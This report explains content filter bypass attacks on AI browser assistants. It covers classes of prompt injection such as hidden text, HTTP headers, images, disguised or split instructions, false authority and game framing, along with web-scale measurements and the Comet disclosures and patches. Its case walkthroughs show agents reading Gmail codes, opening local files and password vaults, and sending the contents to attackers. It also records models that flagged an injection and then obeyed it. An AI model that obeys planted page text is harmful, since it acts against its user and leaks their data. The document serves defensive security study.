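# Content filter bypass attacks on AI browser assistants and how vendors patch them

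## What AI browser assistants do and what their filters check

An AI browser assistant is an AI model that works inside a web browser, either built in by the browser's maker or added by the user as an extension. It reads web pages for the user and answers questions about them, and in many products it also clicks, types, fills in forms and moves from site to site. It is built on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

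Anyone can publish a web page, and some people write text meant for the assistant rather than the person using it. Vendors therefore add content filters, which are meant to keep hostile or harmful content from steering the assistant or appearing in its output. Many of these filters are classifiers, models that label content as safe or as an attack. A bypass is an attack that a filter should have stopped but did not. Researchers published several bypasses in 2025 and 2026, and vendors responded with patches, some of which stayed effective longer than others.

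### Side panel, extension, whole browser

Google and Microsoft add the assistant to browsers that people already use. Gemini in Chrome opens in a side panel, and its answers can draw on up to ten open tabs, as Rijo reported in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (2026).

An extension usually comes from a company other than the browser's maker and reaches the page through broad permissions that the user grants at installation. OpenAI's documentation page *Codex Chrome extension* warns that Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all data on all websites, along with the browsing history from every signed-in device.

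Other companies build the whole browser around the assistant. Examples include Dia and Perplexity's Comet, which appears most often in the security literature. These browsers look much like the other two forms on screen. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional browser window with the assistant in a side panel. The important difference for security is that a company that writes the browser can decide which parts of a page reach the model at all, while the maker of an extension has to work with what the browser exposes.

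OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, shut it down on August 9, 2026, and moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The extension had about 7 million users by October 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). Anthropic includes Claude in Chrome, also an extension, in all its paid plans. Google opened Gemini in Chrome to every Android user in the United States in August 2026 and gave paying subscribers there a version that acts by itself, as Dsilva announced in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026). Microsoft offers Browse with Copilot in Edge, and its browser for companies gained similar abilities in a limited preview in May, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026).

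### Acting inside logged-in accounts

An assistant that only reads can mislead its user with a wrong answer. In agent mode, where it clicks, types and navigates by itself, the same mistake can send a message or spend money, often from the user's signed-in accounts. The mail site or shop generally cannot distinguish the assistant's clicks from the user's, because both come from the same browser session. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed systems, treats browser-based agents as a separate type with higher risks because they can run in the background, start on a trigger and carry out transactions directly.

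Browsers have long limited this kind of damage with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address. For example, a script on a recipe site cannot read the user's mail in another tab.

An AI browser assistant can carry data from one site to another because it keeps an interaction history of instructions, observations and replies. What it read on one site is still available when it writes on the next, so instructions on the second page can make it reveal data from the first without any script. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six underlying models and found such leaks throughout. Some of the leaks need no attacker. In those cases, the user asks for a summary of a page, the assistant includes material from another site embedded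 in that page, and it writes the summary into a text box that the hosting site can read.

Microsoft tells users of Browse with Copilot to keep it away from banking, government identifiers and medical records. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar separation, which users get by choosing the app's browser, with its own cookies and logins, over the extension, which works in their existing Chrome sessions. Keeping an agent away from signed-in accounts makes it less useful, however, because much of what people want an agent to do is on signed-in sites.

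### From the request to the action

Suppose a user has a mailbox open and asks the assistant to summarise the latest email. The harness, the ordinary program code around the model, combines this request with the vendor's standing instructions and then fetches the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two ways to fetch it. The harness can derive text from the page's underlying structure and give each element an identifier, which the model uses to specify where to click. Or it can take a screenshot, in which case the model has to supply coordinates. Some assistants combine the two.

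Anthropic and Google use classifiers to check incoming content. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context, which is everything the model can see when it answers. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google's classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model is working, and it blocks actions based on content it has labelled as an attack.

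The model now processes the request and the email together and produces a summary or a proposed action. Its training is the only safeguard at this stage. Anthropic, for example, plants hostile instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model when it recognises and refuses them. The model learns a tendency to refuse such instructions, but nothing outside the model enforces it.

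The next check is on the model's output, before the harness carries out any action. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a check that compares each consequential action, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Google uses a second model that sees a description of the proposed action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. OpenAI's check is narrower. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either show that information to the user for approval or block the transfer.

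The last check is confirmation by the user. Gemini in Chrome asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as sending an email, according to Google's *Expanding Chrome's AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada*. Claude in Chrome asks before making a purchase. A confirmation request helps only if it appears and the user reads it, and vendors are under pressure to show fewer of them. By default, the newer side panel of Claude in Chrome approves lower-risk actions automatically, so the screening model makes many routine decisions instead of the user. OpenAI lets users of its Codex extension turn off the confirmation request that normally appears before each new website, and labels the setting an elevated risk.

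When an email is harmless, the user notices little of this and just sees the summary in the panel. But an attacker's email may contain text that a human reader cannot see and that tells the assistant to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Anthropic used a similar example to explain the danger when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5. The incoming classifier may flag the hidden text. If it does not, the model may still ignore the instruction, the output check may flag forwarding mail as unrelated to a summary, or a confirmation prompt may show the user the outgoing message. The attack has to get past every check the product has, but this protection is limited because the checks do not fail independently. Text that looks like a plausible request can get past both the classifier and the model for the same reason.

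### One stream of text

A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the web page as one continuous sequence of tokens. It has no partition to keep the user's commands apart from the page's text, which would be the remedy in an ordinary program.

Developers mark the parts of this sequence with role tags, which label where each piece of text came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the intended ranking: the vendor's instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat a web page as information, never as instructions. Models learn to follow this ranking imperfectly. Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that style outweighed the tag. The models mostly represented text that sounded like a user's as coming from the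 user, even inside tags that marked it as outside content. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never executes the data. A language model has no comparable separation between instructions and data because it only predicts the next token, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without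 its privileges can manipulate into misusing them.

Filters have difficulty detecting malicious instructions because emails and web pages are full of legitimate ones. A request to send a report to a certain address is routine from a manager but an attack from a stranger, and the wording can be identical. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish the two, because the difference depends on who wrote it and what the user wants. OpenAI compares detecting a well-developed attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Lists of known bad phrases are even less effective because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

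Knowing who wrote each part of a page would help, but much of that information is lost before the page reaches the model. Iqbal cites measurements showing third parties on 92% of web pages, with 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. The browser tracks at least some of the boundaries between these parties' content and the site's own, but the harness turns both an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button into plain text. A second language model could guess who wrote what, but it would rely on the same sort of judgment that the attacker set out to fool.

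### Two kinds of attacker

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the assistant reads, so that it serves the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get help that the assistant should refuse. For example, Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from bypassing captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, so a user who talks it into solving one has jailbroken it.

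Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in technique, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections because in both cases a text imitates a source with more authority than its real one. The defences overlap much less. Asking the user to confirm an action can help against a planted instruction, because the user does not want the attack to succeed, but it is useless against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Comparing the action with the user's request does not stop a jailbreak either, because the two match. The remaining defences against jailbreaks are the model's training and any classifier that looks for harmful requests or output. Such a classifier may miss a prompt injection that is politely worded and aims only to forward one email, which would be acceptable if the user had asked for it.

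### Attack success and false alarms

No filter catches every attack, and filters can also flag harmless content, so it matters how often each error occurs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages or requests that a filter flags.

Suppose a tester builds 20 hostile pages and attacks the assistant 50 times on each, for 1,000 attempts. If the attacker reaches the goal in 30 attempts, spread across 6 pages, the attack success rate is 3% by attempt and 30% by scenario (6 of 20 pages). If the filter also flags 10 of 1,000 harmless pages, its false-positive rate is 1%.

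When attacks are rare, even a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless pages will produce mostly false warnings. If one page in 10,000 is hostile and the filter catches 90% of attacks, then out of 100,000 pages it will flag 9 of the 10 hostile ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one warning in a hundred is real, and people who see that many false warnings tend to dismiss them. A vendor can make the filter stricter to catch the tenth hostile page, but this will usually cause more false alarms.

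Published rates depend just as much on how attacks are counted. For its test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave a simulated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, measured the share of attacks that succeeded, and wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with the user's full privileges in banking, email and company systems. Such a low rate matters largely because of volume. If assistants read the same planted comment 10,000 times, a 1% success rate means 100 hijacked sessions. For Claude in Chrome with the later model Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives a rate below 0.08%, which would mean fewer than eight. But that figure comes from tests that combine techniques already known to work, and a real attacker can look for new ones.

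## The general classes of bypass and how common they are on live websites

A content filter can check only the text it receives, and it must judge whether that text looks like an attack. The bypasses researchers have published fall into seven broad classes. Three keep the attacker's instructions out of the text the filter receives, two change the form of the instructions so that the filter does not recognise them, and two make the instructions sound legitimate.

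Attackers often combine classes of bypass. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injection attempts, all aimed at an AI system that reviews ads. The attacker hid and worded the same message in many ways because only one version had to get through.

### Instructions outside the filter's view

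The best-known class is text that people cannot see but the model can read. It works because many harnesses extract the words from a page's code and ignore the styling rules that tell the browser not to display some of them. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a mock council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions, five of them concealed. The text extractor dropped two, and the other four reached the model indistinguishable from the page's ordinary text.

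Hiding text mainly keeps the user from noticing it. A classifier that receives the same extracted text as the assistant still gets the hidden words and may flag them, but one that works from the visible page will miss them. If the classifier also receives the styling, it can treat concealment as evidence of an attack, although ordinary pages hide a good deal of text too, such as collapsed menus and screen-reader labels.

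Content can also reach the model by a route that the filter does not scan, because the designer assumed that the filter receives everything the model receives. For example, a web server sends headers with every page, which are short technical lines that browsers process but never display. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found that even ordinary tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, could bring header text into the context of Claude models running in Anthropic's coding tool. Page addresses and text that a script adds after the scan can also carry instructions. Developers can fix this by scanning everything as it enters the model's context, as Anthropic does in Claude in Chrome, but they have to remember to do so each time they give the assistant a new kind of input.

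Instructions in images get past filters that check only text, but a model that works from screenshots can still read them. Unit 42 found one page that drew its instructions as an image while the page was loading, so a scan of the page's original code would not have found them as text. To close this gap, a vendor has to extract the words from every image before the check or use a classifier that can read images.

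### Instructions the filter does not recognise

Disguised text reaches the classifier in a form that the classifier does not recognize as an attack. The attacker may alter the characters, encode the words or switch to another language. The main model is usually larger than the filter and better at recovering meaning from disguised text, so it may reconstruct an instruction that a phrase list or a small classifier let through as noise. Developers can convert text to a standard form before scanning it, which works for the disguises they know about. They can also use a larger classifier, but this takes more time and computing on every page.

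An attacker can also split an instruction across several places on a page or several turns of a conversation. Many filters check content in pieces, so they can miss an instruction that is dangerous only as a whole. On a page, each fragment may look harmless until the harness joins them in the text it assembles for the model. Over several turns, the attacker can lead the assistant through steps that each seem reasonable. To catch these attacks, the filter would have to check the combined text or the whole sequence of turns, where a short instruction is harder to pick out.

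### Instructions that sound legitimate

An attacker can falsely claim authority without hiding or disguising the text, by presenting it as a security update or as a message from the vendor, an administrator or a compliance team. A filter that looks for hostile language misses this text because the wording is official. The model may then accept the claim because of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

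Users sometimes authorize an attack by accident. In Andrews's tests, the Claude models did not act on the planted headers by default, but they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions. Nine runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they illustrate why a filter has trouble with this class, since the user had asked the model to take instructions from the page.

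Fictional framing presents a harmful action as part of a story or game. Designers expect the model to apply its safety rules to what an action does, but the fiction gives it different rules to follow. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) describes an attack named BioShocking, in which researchers got AI browsers to reveal sensitive data by presenting the request as a game. Classifiers also have difficulty detecting fictional framing, because many harmless pages contain games and stories, and blocking them all would produce many false alarms.

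### Counting injections on the public web

All of these classes work in demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, first published in April 2026) examined what people actually put on websites by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. "Indirect" means that the instructions are planted in a page rather than typed by the user. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

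The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, collected from known attacks and expanded with variant wordings, and found 27,860 matches. They then removed the tutorials, news stories and code samples that merely quoted an attack, partly by grouping similar cases and partly by reading individual ones. That left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. More than half of the matches were false alarms, and a content filter built on the same phrases would have the same problem.

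To get a fuller picture of what injections look like, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They searched both services for attack phrases, so the combined set of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The set is repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of it and a single template appearing on 1,018 of the hosts. The number of people writing these texts is probably much smaller than the number of sites that carry them.

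About 70% of the texts were in places that browsers never display, such as headers and code comments. Counting those hidden by styling, 87% were invisible. The texts also tended to stay online. When the researchers looked for copies of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, about two thirds of those they retrieved already contained an injection.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. This last group is small but important, because a comment lets an attacker plant instructions on a site the victim already trusts. The 1.8% is probably an undercount, since Common Crawl contains little from social media or pages behind a login.

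Andrews's scan of headers a year later also found few injections. In 217 million page responses from September 2026, it found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers simply pointed to another resource. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks.

### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with one or more objectives, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

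| Objective | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems | 4,093 | 27% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the AI's instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

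Much of this has little to do with people who use AI browser assistants. The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and many of the texts seem to be protests by site owners who don't want AI companies to take their work. An assistant that obeyed one of these protests might give its user a page of random numbers instead of a summary, which is annoying but does little lasting harm. The promotional texts are a form of search manipulation and could mislead someone who asks for a recommendation. The plainly dangerous texts make up only about 1% of the set: the 13 attempts at theft and 157 attempts to make the AI system run commands, some of them destructive.

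Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl with a similar method and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had a Gemini model classify the matches and then checked them by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away and a small number of malicious texts, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, and 32% growth in such a small category may mean only a handful of additional pages.

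Unit 42's figures look more alarming. In its telemetry, the data its systems collect automatically, the most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). But Unit 42 classified each text by the instruction it contained, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as a critical attack even if its author was joking. Google's researchers thought the destructive texts they found were unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 also didn't publish the number of pages behind its percentages, so readers can't tell how many pages the 14.2% represents.

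Unit 42's individual cases are better evidence that some people do intend harm. Four of the twelve it described in detail tried to make an agent spend money, through a donation, a purchase of running shoes, a subscription and a transfer of $5,000. Another promoted a site that impersonated a betting company. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found two similar campaigns. One used fake software documentation to make coding agents pay $3 for a worthless licence key, and the other promoted an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, including financial fraud and attempts to steal the keys that programs use to access online services.

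### Plain wording, and what phrase searches miss

Unit 42 identified 22 techniques in its data, ten for delivering an instruction and twelve for wording or encoding it to get past safeguards. It calls the second group "jailbreak methods", although the attacks are prompt injections. Social engineering, which here means persuasion through urgency, claimed authority or role-play, made up 85.2% of these jailbreak methods, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

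The social engineering category is also very broad. All twelve of Unit 42's detailed cases are labeled social engineering, even a bare command to repeat one word millions of times. The 85.2% figure is better read as a sign that most attacks use ordinary, undisguised language. Split instructions and garbled text each accounted for only 1.8%.

Khodayari and colleagues likewise found that 99% of the injections they found were direct commands to the model to drop its current task. This is partly because many of the phrases they searched for were such commands. Their search would miss polite and plausible requests, disguised wording, text in images, and instructions shown only to AI agents while all other visitors, including Common Crawl, get a clean page. The researchers therefore describe their figures as a lower bound.

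The two studies also differ on how many injections are visible. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its delivery methods as visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 injections that a person could see. Some of the gap comes from headers, which make up about half of the larger study's injections and are missing from Unit 42's list of techniques. Different definitions may explain some of the rest. Unit 42 counted text in a page's footer as visible, though few people read that far down, while Khodayari and colleagues counted text outside the visible part of the window as hidden.

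A scan of the public web can establish only that somebody published an instruction, not that an assistant read or obeyed it. Even for the scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad-review system in actual use. Vendors can better see what reaches their assistants, and Perplexity has collected attacks from production.

### How often models obey

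To measure how often models obey injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the complete server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as the browser had rendered it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 runs.

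The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6% of attempts. The rate varied widely with the form of the page, from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% for both the code and the snapshot and 0.2% for the complete response. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so the model receives it as one more sentence on the page. Small models did worst, following the instruction in 8% of plain-text attempts.

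The low attack success rates for the longer forms are partly misleading, because an attack can't succeed when the model fails to answer. The complete response was so long that 25.8% of those runs ended in an error, as did 20.3% of the runs with page code. The snapshot is a more useful comparison because its attack success rate was 1.1%, with errors in only 3.5% of runs. A vendor could therefore reduce the risk somewhat by giving the model a structured version of the page instead of bare text.

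The two closed models in the test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, more often than the other groups did. But in six runs across the whole experiment, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning the user about the page and then answering in the style it specified. A vendor that relies on the model to report attacks therefore also needs a way to stop the model from acting on them.

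None of these runs involved a browser assistant with access to accounts, and summarizing a page is a fairly safe task. Zscaler's test was closer to agent mode. The company ran its own agent on the scam sites with 26 different models, and 4 of them made the fraudulent payment, according to Mascellino. Two models judged the imitation cryptocurrency site to be genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site.

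## Perplexity Comet: reports and patches from 2025 to 2026

Perplexity hired outside testers before it released Comet, but other researchers have kept reporting flaws in the browser since then. Most of their reports describe the same weakness: the assistant can mistake text from outside sources for the user's request. Comet's record gives some idea of what a patch can achieve while that weakness remains.

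### The audit before launch

The security company Trail of Bits audited Comet for Perplexity in April 2025 and published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* in February 2026. The auditors first mapped how data could travel between the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the assistant sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history carry data between the two, so anyone who can steer those tools can extract private data.

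The auditors found four prompt injection techniques for steering the assistant. In each one, text on a page is disguised as something the assistant should obey: guidance on summarising the page, a security check, a system message, or a message from the user. The auditors used these techniques to build five working exploits. In each exploit, when the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, the assistant collected the user's email from Gmail and sent it to the attacker's server.

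The techniques worked especially well together. In one exploit, a fake message from the user authorised the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site, and a second page used that permission. Another exploit worked only because the auditors had made typing errors in a fake system message. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. This makes patches hard to test, because an assistant that refuses one wording may still obey a nearly identical one.

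Trail of Bits made five recommendations to companies that build such products:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Treat system instructions, user input and external content as separate trust levels, each with its own validation rules.
- Test regularly against a growing library of injection techniques.
- Give the agent only the permissions its core function needs.
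- Apply ordinary security controls, such as input validation and monitoring, to whatever the model reads.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits published no retest, so the only evidence for this is Perplexity's own statement. Perplexity may well have blocked the five exploits, but following the second recommendation would take much more than that.

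### Brave's first report

In July 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, found a flaw in how Comet handled web pages. Brave was developing an agent mode for its own assistant, Leo, and examined Comet for comparison. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's instructions.

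Brave's demonstration used a Reddit comment whose text was hidden until a reader chose to reveal it. When the user asked Comet to summarise the discussion, the assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail, and posted both in a public reply. An attacker could then take over the account. Injections found on the public web are rarely in comments.

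Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity acknowledged it and issued a first fix two days later. On July 28 Brave tested the browser again, judged the fix incomplete and sent Perplexity more details. Chaikin and Sahib do not explain which part of the attack still worked. A test on August 13 suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published its findings on August 20. Brave later found in further tests that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here", and reported the problem again.

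So Brave had accepted a fix that later proved inadequate. Repeating a demonstration can show that it no longer works, but not that the browser now keeps page text separate from the user's request. Brave does not describe the later variant, so it's unclear whether Perplexity had blocked only certain wordings or had tried to separate the two but done so incompletely.

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four defences. The browser should mark page content as untrusted when sending it to the model, check each proposed action against the user's request, ask the user before any sensitive action, and keep agent mode separate from ordinary browsing so that users don't enter it by accident. Separating agent mode fits this case best, because an assistant does not need access to the user's mail to summarise a Reddit discussion.

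Brave had an obvious interest in a competitor's flaws, and its post also promotes the care it is taking with Leo. But Perplexity acknowledged this flaw, so the rivalry is more a reason to discount Brave's tone than its evidence. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a short comment on Brave's post, Willison (2025) was harsher, describing "security holes you can drive a truck through".

### Screenshots, links and a disputed claim

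On October 1, 2025, Brave reported a second attack route with the same cause as the one from July. Comet lets users ask questions about screenshots of a page. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that an image could contain text too faint for a person to notice, which Comet extracted and passed to the model with the user's question. The model could then use the browser's tools on the attacker's behalf.

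Brave published the details on October 21. The post's timeline lists no reply from Perplexity, no fix and no retest. The post also describes a related flaw in Fellou, another AI browser, where the user only had to ask the assistant to open a hostile page. Chaikin and Sahib concluded that AI browsers as a category had the problem, which would include what Brave plans for Leo.

Perplexity responded unevenly to reports from other companies that autumn. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) describes a finding by LayerX, a browser security company, that hidden instructions in a link could direct Comet to the user's connected email and calendar. Perplexity could not identify any security impact and marked the report as not applicable, according to *Prompt Injection in Production*, a post on a site for developers. LayerX later reported BioShocking, the attack that presents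 a request as a game, and most of the affected vendors had not fixed it by June 30, 2026, according to Horne.

Another security company, ActiveFence, found that hidden prompts could make Comet show phishing links to its user. Perplexity reassessed the flaw after the first disclosure and raised its classification, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025).

The cybersecurity company SquareX said that a hidden programming interface in Comet could let attackers run commands on the user's computer. Perplexity called this "entirely false" and said that the interface required developer mode, the user's consent and manual installation of an extension. SquareX replied, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration and that outside researchers had replicated the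 attack. A silent update would be hard to reconcile with Perplexity's denial, but it was SquareX that reported the update.

### Perplexity's layers

Perplexity describes Comet's security as several layers of defence, which include its detection system, BrowseSafe. According to AiNews' *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents*, a fast automatic detector looks for injections, a larger model can take over when the detector is uncertain, and policy checks and user confirmations add protection.

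Evoke Security (2025) reports that Comet asks for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, and notifies the user when it detects something suspicious. In November 2025 Perplexity added a visible record of the assistant's actions and safeguards around logins and purchases, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

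Layered defences are reasonable because nobody can fully solve the problem at any one point, but several of these layers still need a model to recognise that something is wrong. A confirmation protects the user only if Comet classes the action as sensitive, and a warning helps only if it comes before the data leaves. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, had already found an attack in October in which neither a confirmation nor a warning came in time.

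### PleaseFix: local files

PleaseFix is Zenity's name for a family of attacks on AI browsers that start from ordinary content, such as a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the first of two such attacks on Comet. Any browser can open files stored on the user's computer, but ordinarily the user has to ask for this. Comet's agent could decide for itself that a task required it.

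Zenity's researchers sent a test account an invitation with normal meeting details at the top and hostile instructions further down, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant went to a site the researchers controlled, searched the computer for a file containing dummy credentials, read it and sent the contents to an outside server. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click" because the user does nothing after making the request. In one version Comet warned the user after sending the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

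Zenity calls the cause intent collision, meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. The attack combined several of the classes already described, including hidden text, false authority, a change of language and a game-like story. Each step looked like part of accepting a meeting, so the assistant had no obvious point at which to stop.

Zenity Labs acted as an adaptive attacker, using two of its own accounts to revise the attack text against many different user requests until it worked reliably. Nothing limited how often it could try. A criminal could do the same and then send the victim a single invitation. Zenity notes that these practice attempts give the vendor a chance to detect the attacker, although Comet evidently did not stop Zenity's.

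Zenity reported the flaw on October 22, 2025. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the report, raised it to the top severity level a month later, and Perplexity contacted the researchers on December 4, 43 days after the report. Perplexity had issued a first fix for Brave's report within two days.

The fix that Perplexity sent for testing on January 23, 2026 added a block in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever its instructions. Users can still open them by hand. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation. Zenity Labs approved of the block because it treats the agent as untrusted and takes the decision away from the model.

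Four days later the researchers confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but they reached the same files by writing the address in another form. Perplexity started on a second patch that day and issued it on February 11. Zenity confirmed the repair on February 13, which was 114 days after its report. Zenity had extended its publication deadline from 90 days to 120 to give Perplexity time.

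### PleaseFix: the password vault

Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post describes an attack on 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. By default, the 1Password extension that Zenity tested could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically sign the browser in to the user's vault. Comet's agent worked in the same session, so it had the same access.

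Another calendar invitation led the assistant to open the user's 1Password vault, reveal a stored password and send it to the researchers. In a second demonstration, the assistant changed the 1Password account's password and collected the recovery details needed to sign in elsewhere. Multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in with these credentials, and a company's single sign-on would have prevented the password change. Neither would have stopped the assistant from copying passwords out of the open vault.

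Zenity reported this attack to both companies on November 3, 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but on January 30 it published an advisory and added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask the user before filling in a password. According to the March 3 press release that made PleaseFix public (Zenity, 2026), 1Password believes the root cause lay in how Comet runs its agent. That view suits 1Password, but Zenity's demonstration supports it, since the assistant used the vault as a signed-in user would and broke none of its protections.

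On February 13, Perplexity improved its detection of this type of injection, made the agent stricter about confirmations, and let users and companies block the agent from sites they choose. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest measure because it works regardless of what the model has read, and says it would have prevented the whole attack. But users have to add each sensitive site themselves, and 1Password's new protections are also optional.

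The researchers did not report retesting the vault attack with default settings. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* described the flaws as patched, while The Decoder pointed out that some of the fixes were optional and the default configuration remained exposed. The Decoder's account is more accurate for the vault attack. Zenity's press release also overstates the fixes when it says Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in how the agent acts, because Zenity's own technical posts describe a block on one kind of address, an optional list of sites and some improvement in the model's judgement.

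### What the fixes changed

Better detection and stricter confirmations make particular attacks less likely to succeed, but they leave the decision to a model that an attacker can keep testing. The block on local files and the list of forbidden sites are ordinary code that limits what the assistant can do when it fails to recognise an injection. They are a real change in how Comet handles its own agent, and the closest Perplexity came to following Trail of Bits' advice on permissions. None of the fixes the researchers describe reliably separates page text from the user's request inside the model, and it is doubtful that any vendor could build one that does.

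In August 2026, Zenity presented a wider set of attacks on Comet and four other assistants at Black Hat, a security conference. By then it had bypassed Comet's file block a second time, even though the block was enforced in code, by again altering the form of the address. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes this bypass, and Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported it on August 7. Zenity also disclosed it to Perplexity, but Zenity's page records no confirmed fix.

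A filter for forbidden addresses has some of the same weakness as a filter for forbidden phrases, because both can be written in more than one way. But a browser accepts far fewer ways of writing an address than a language offers for wording a request, and developers can test them systematically. The file block is therefore worth repairing, unlike a phrase list.

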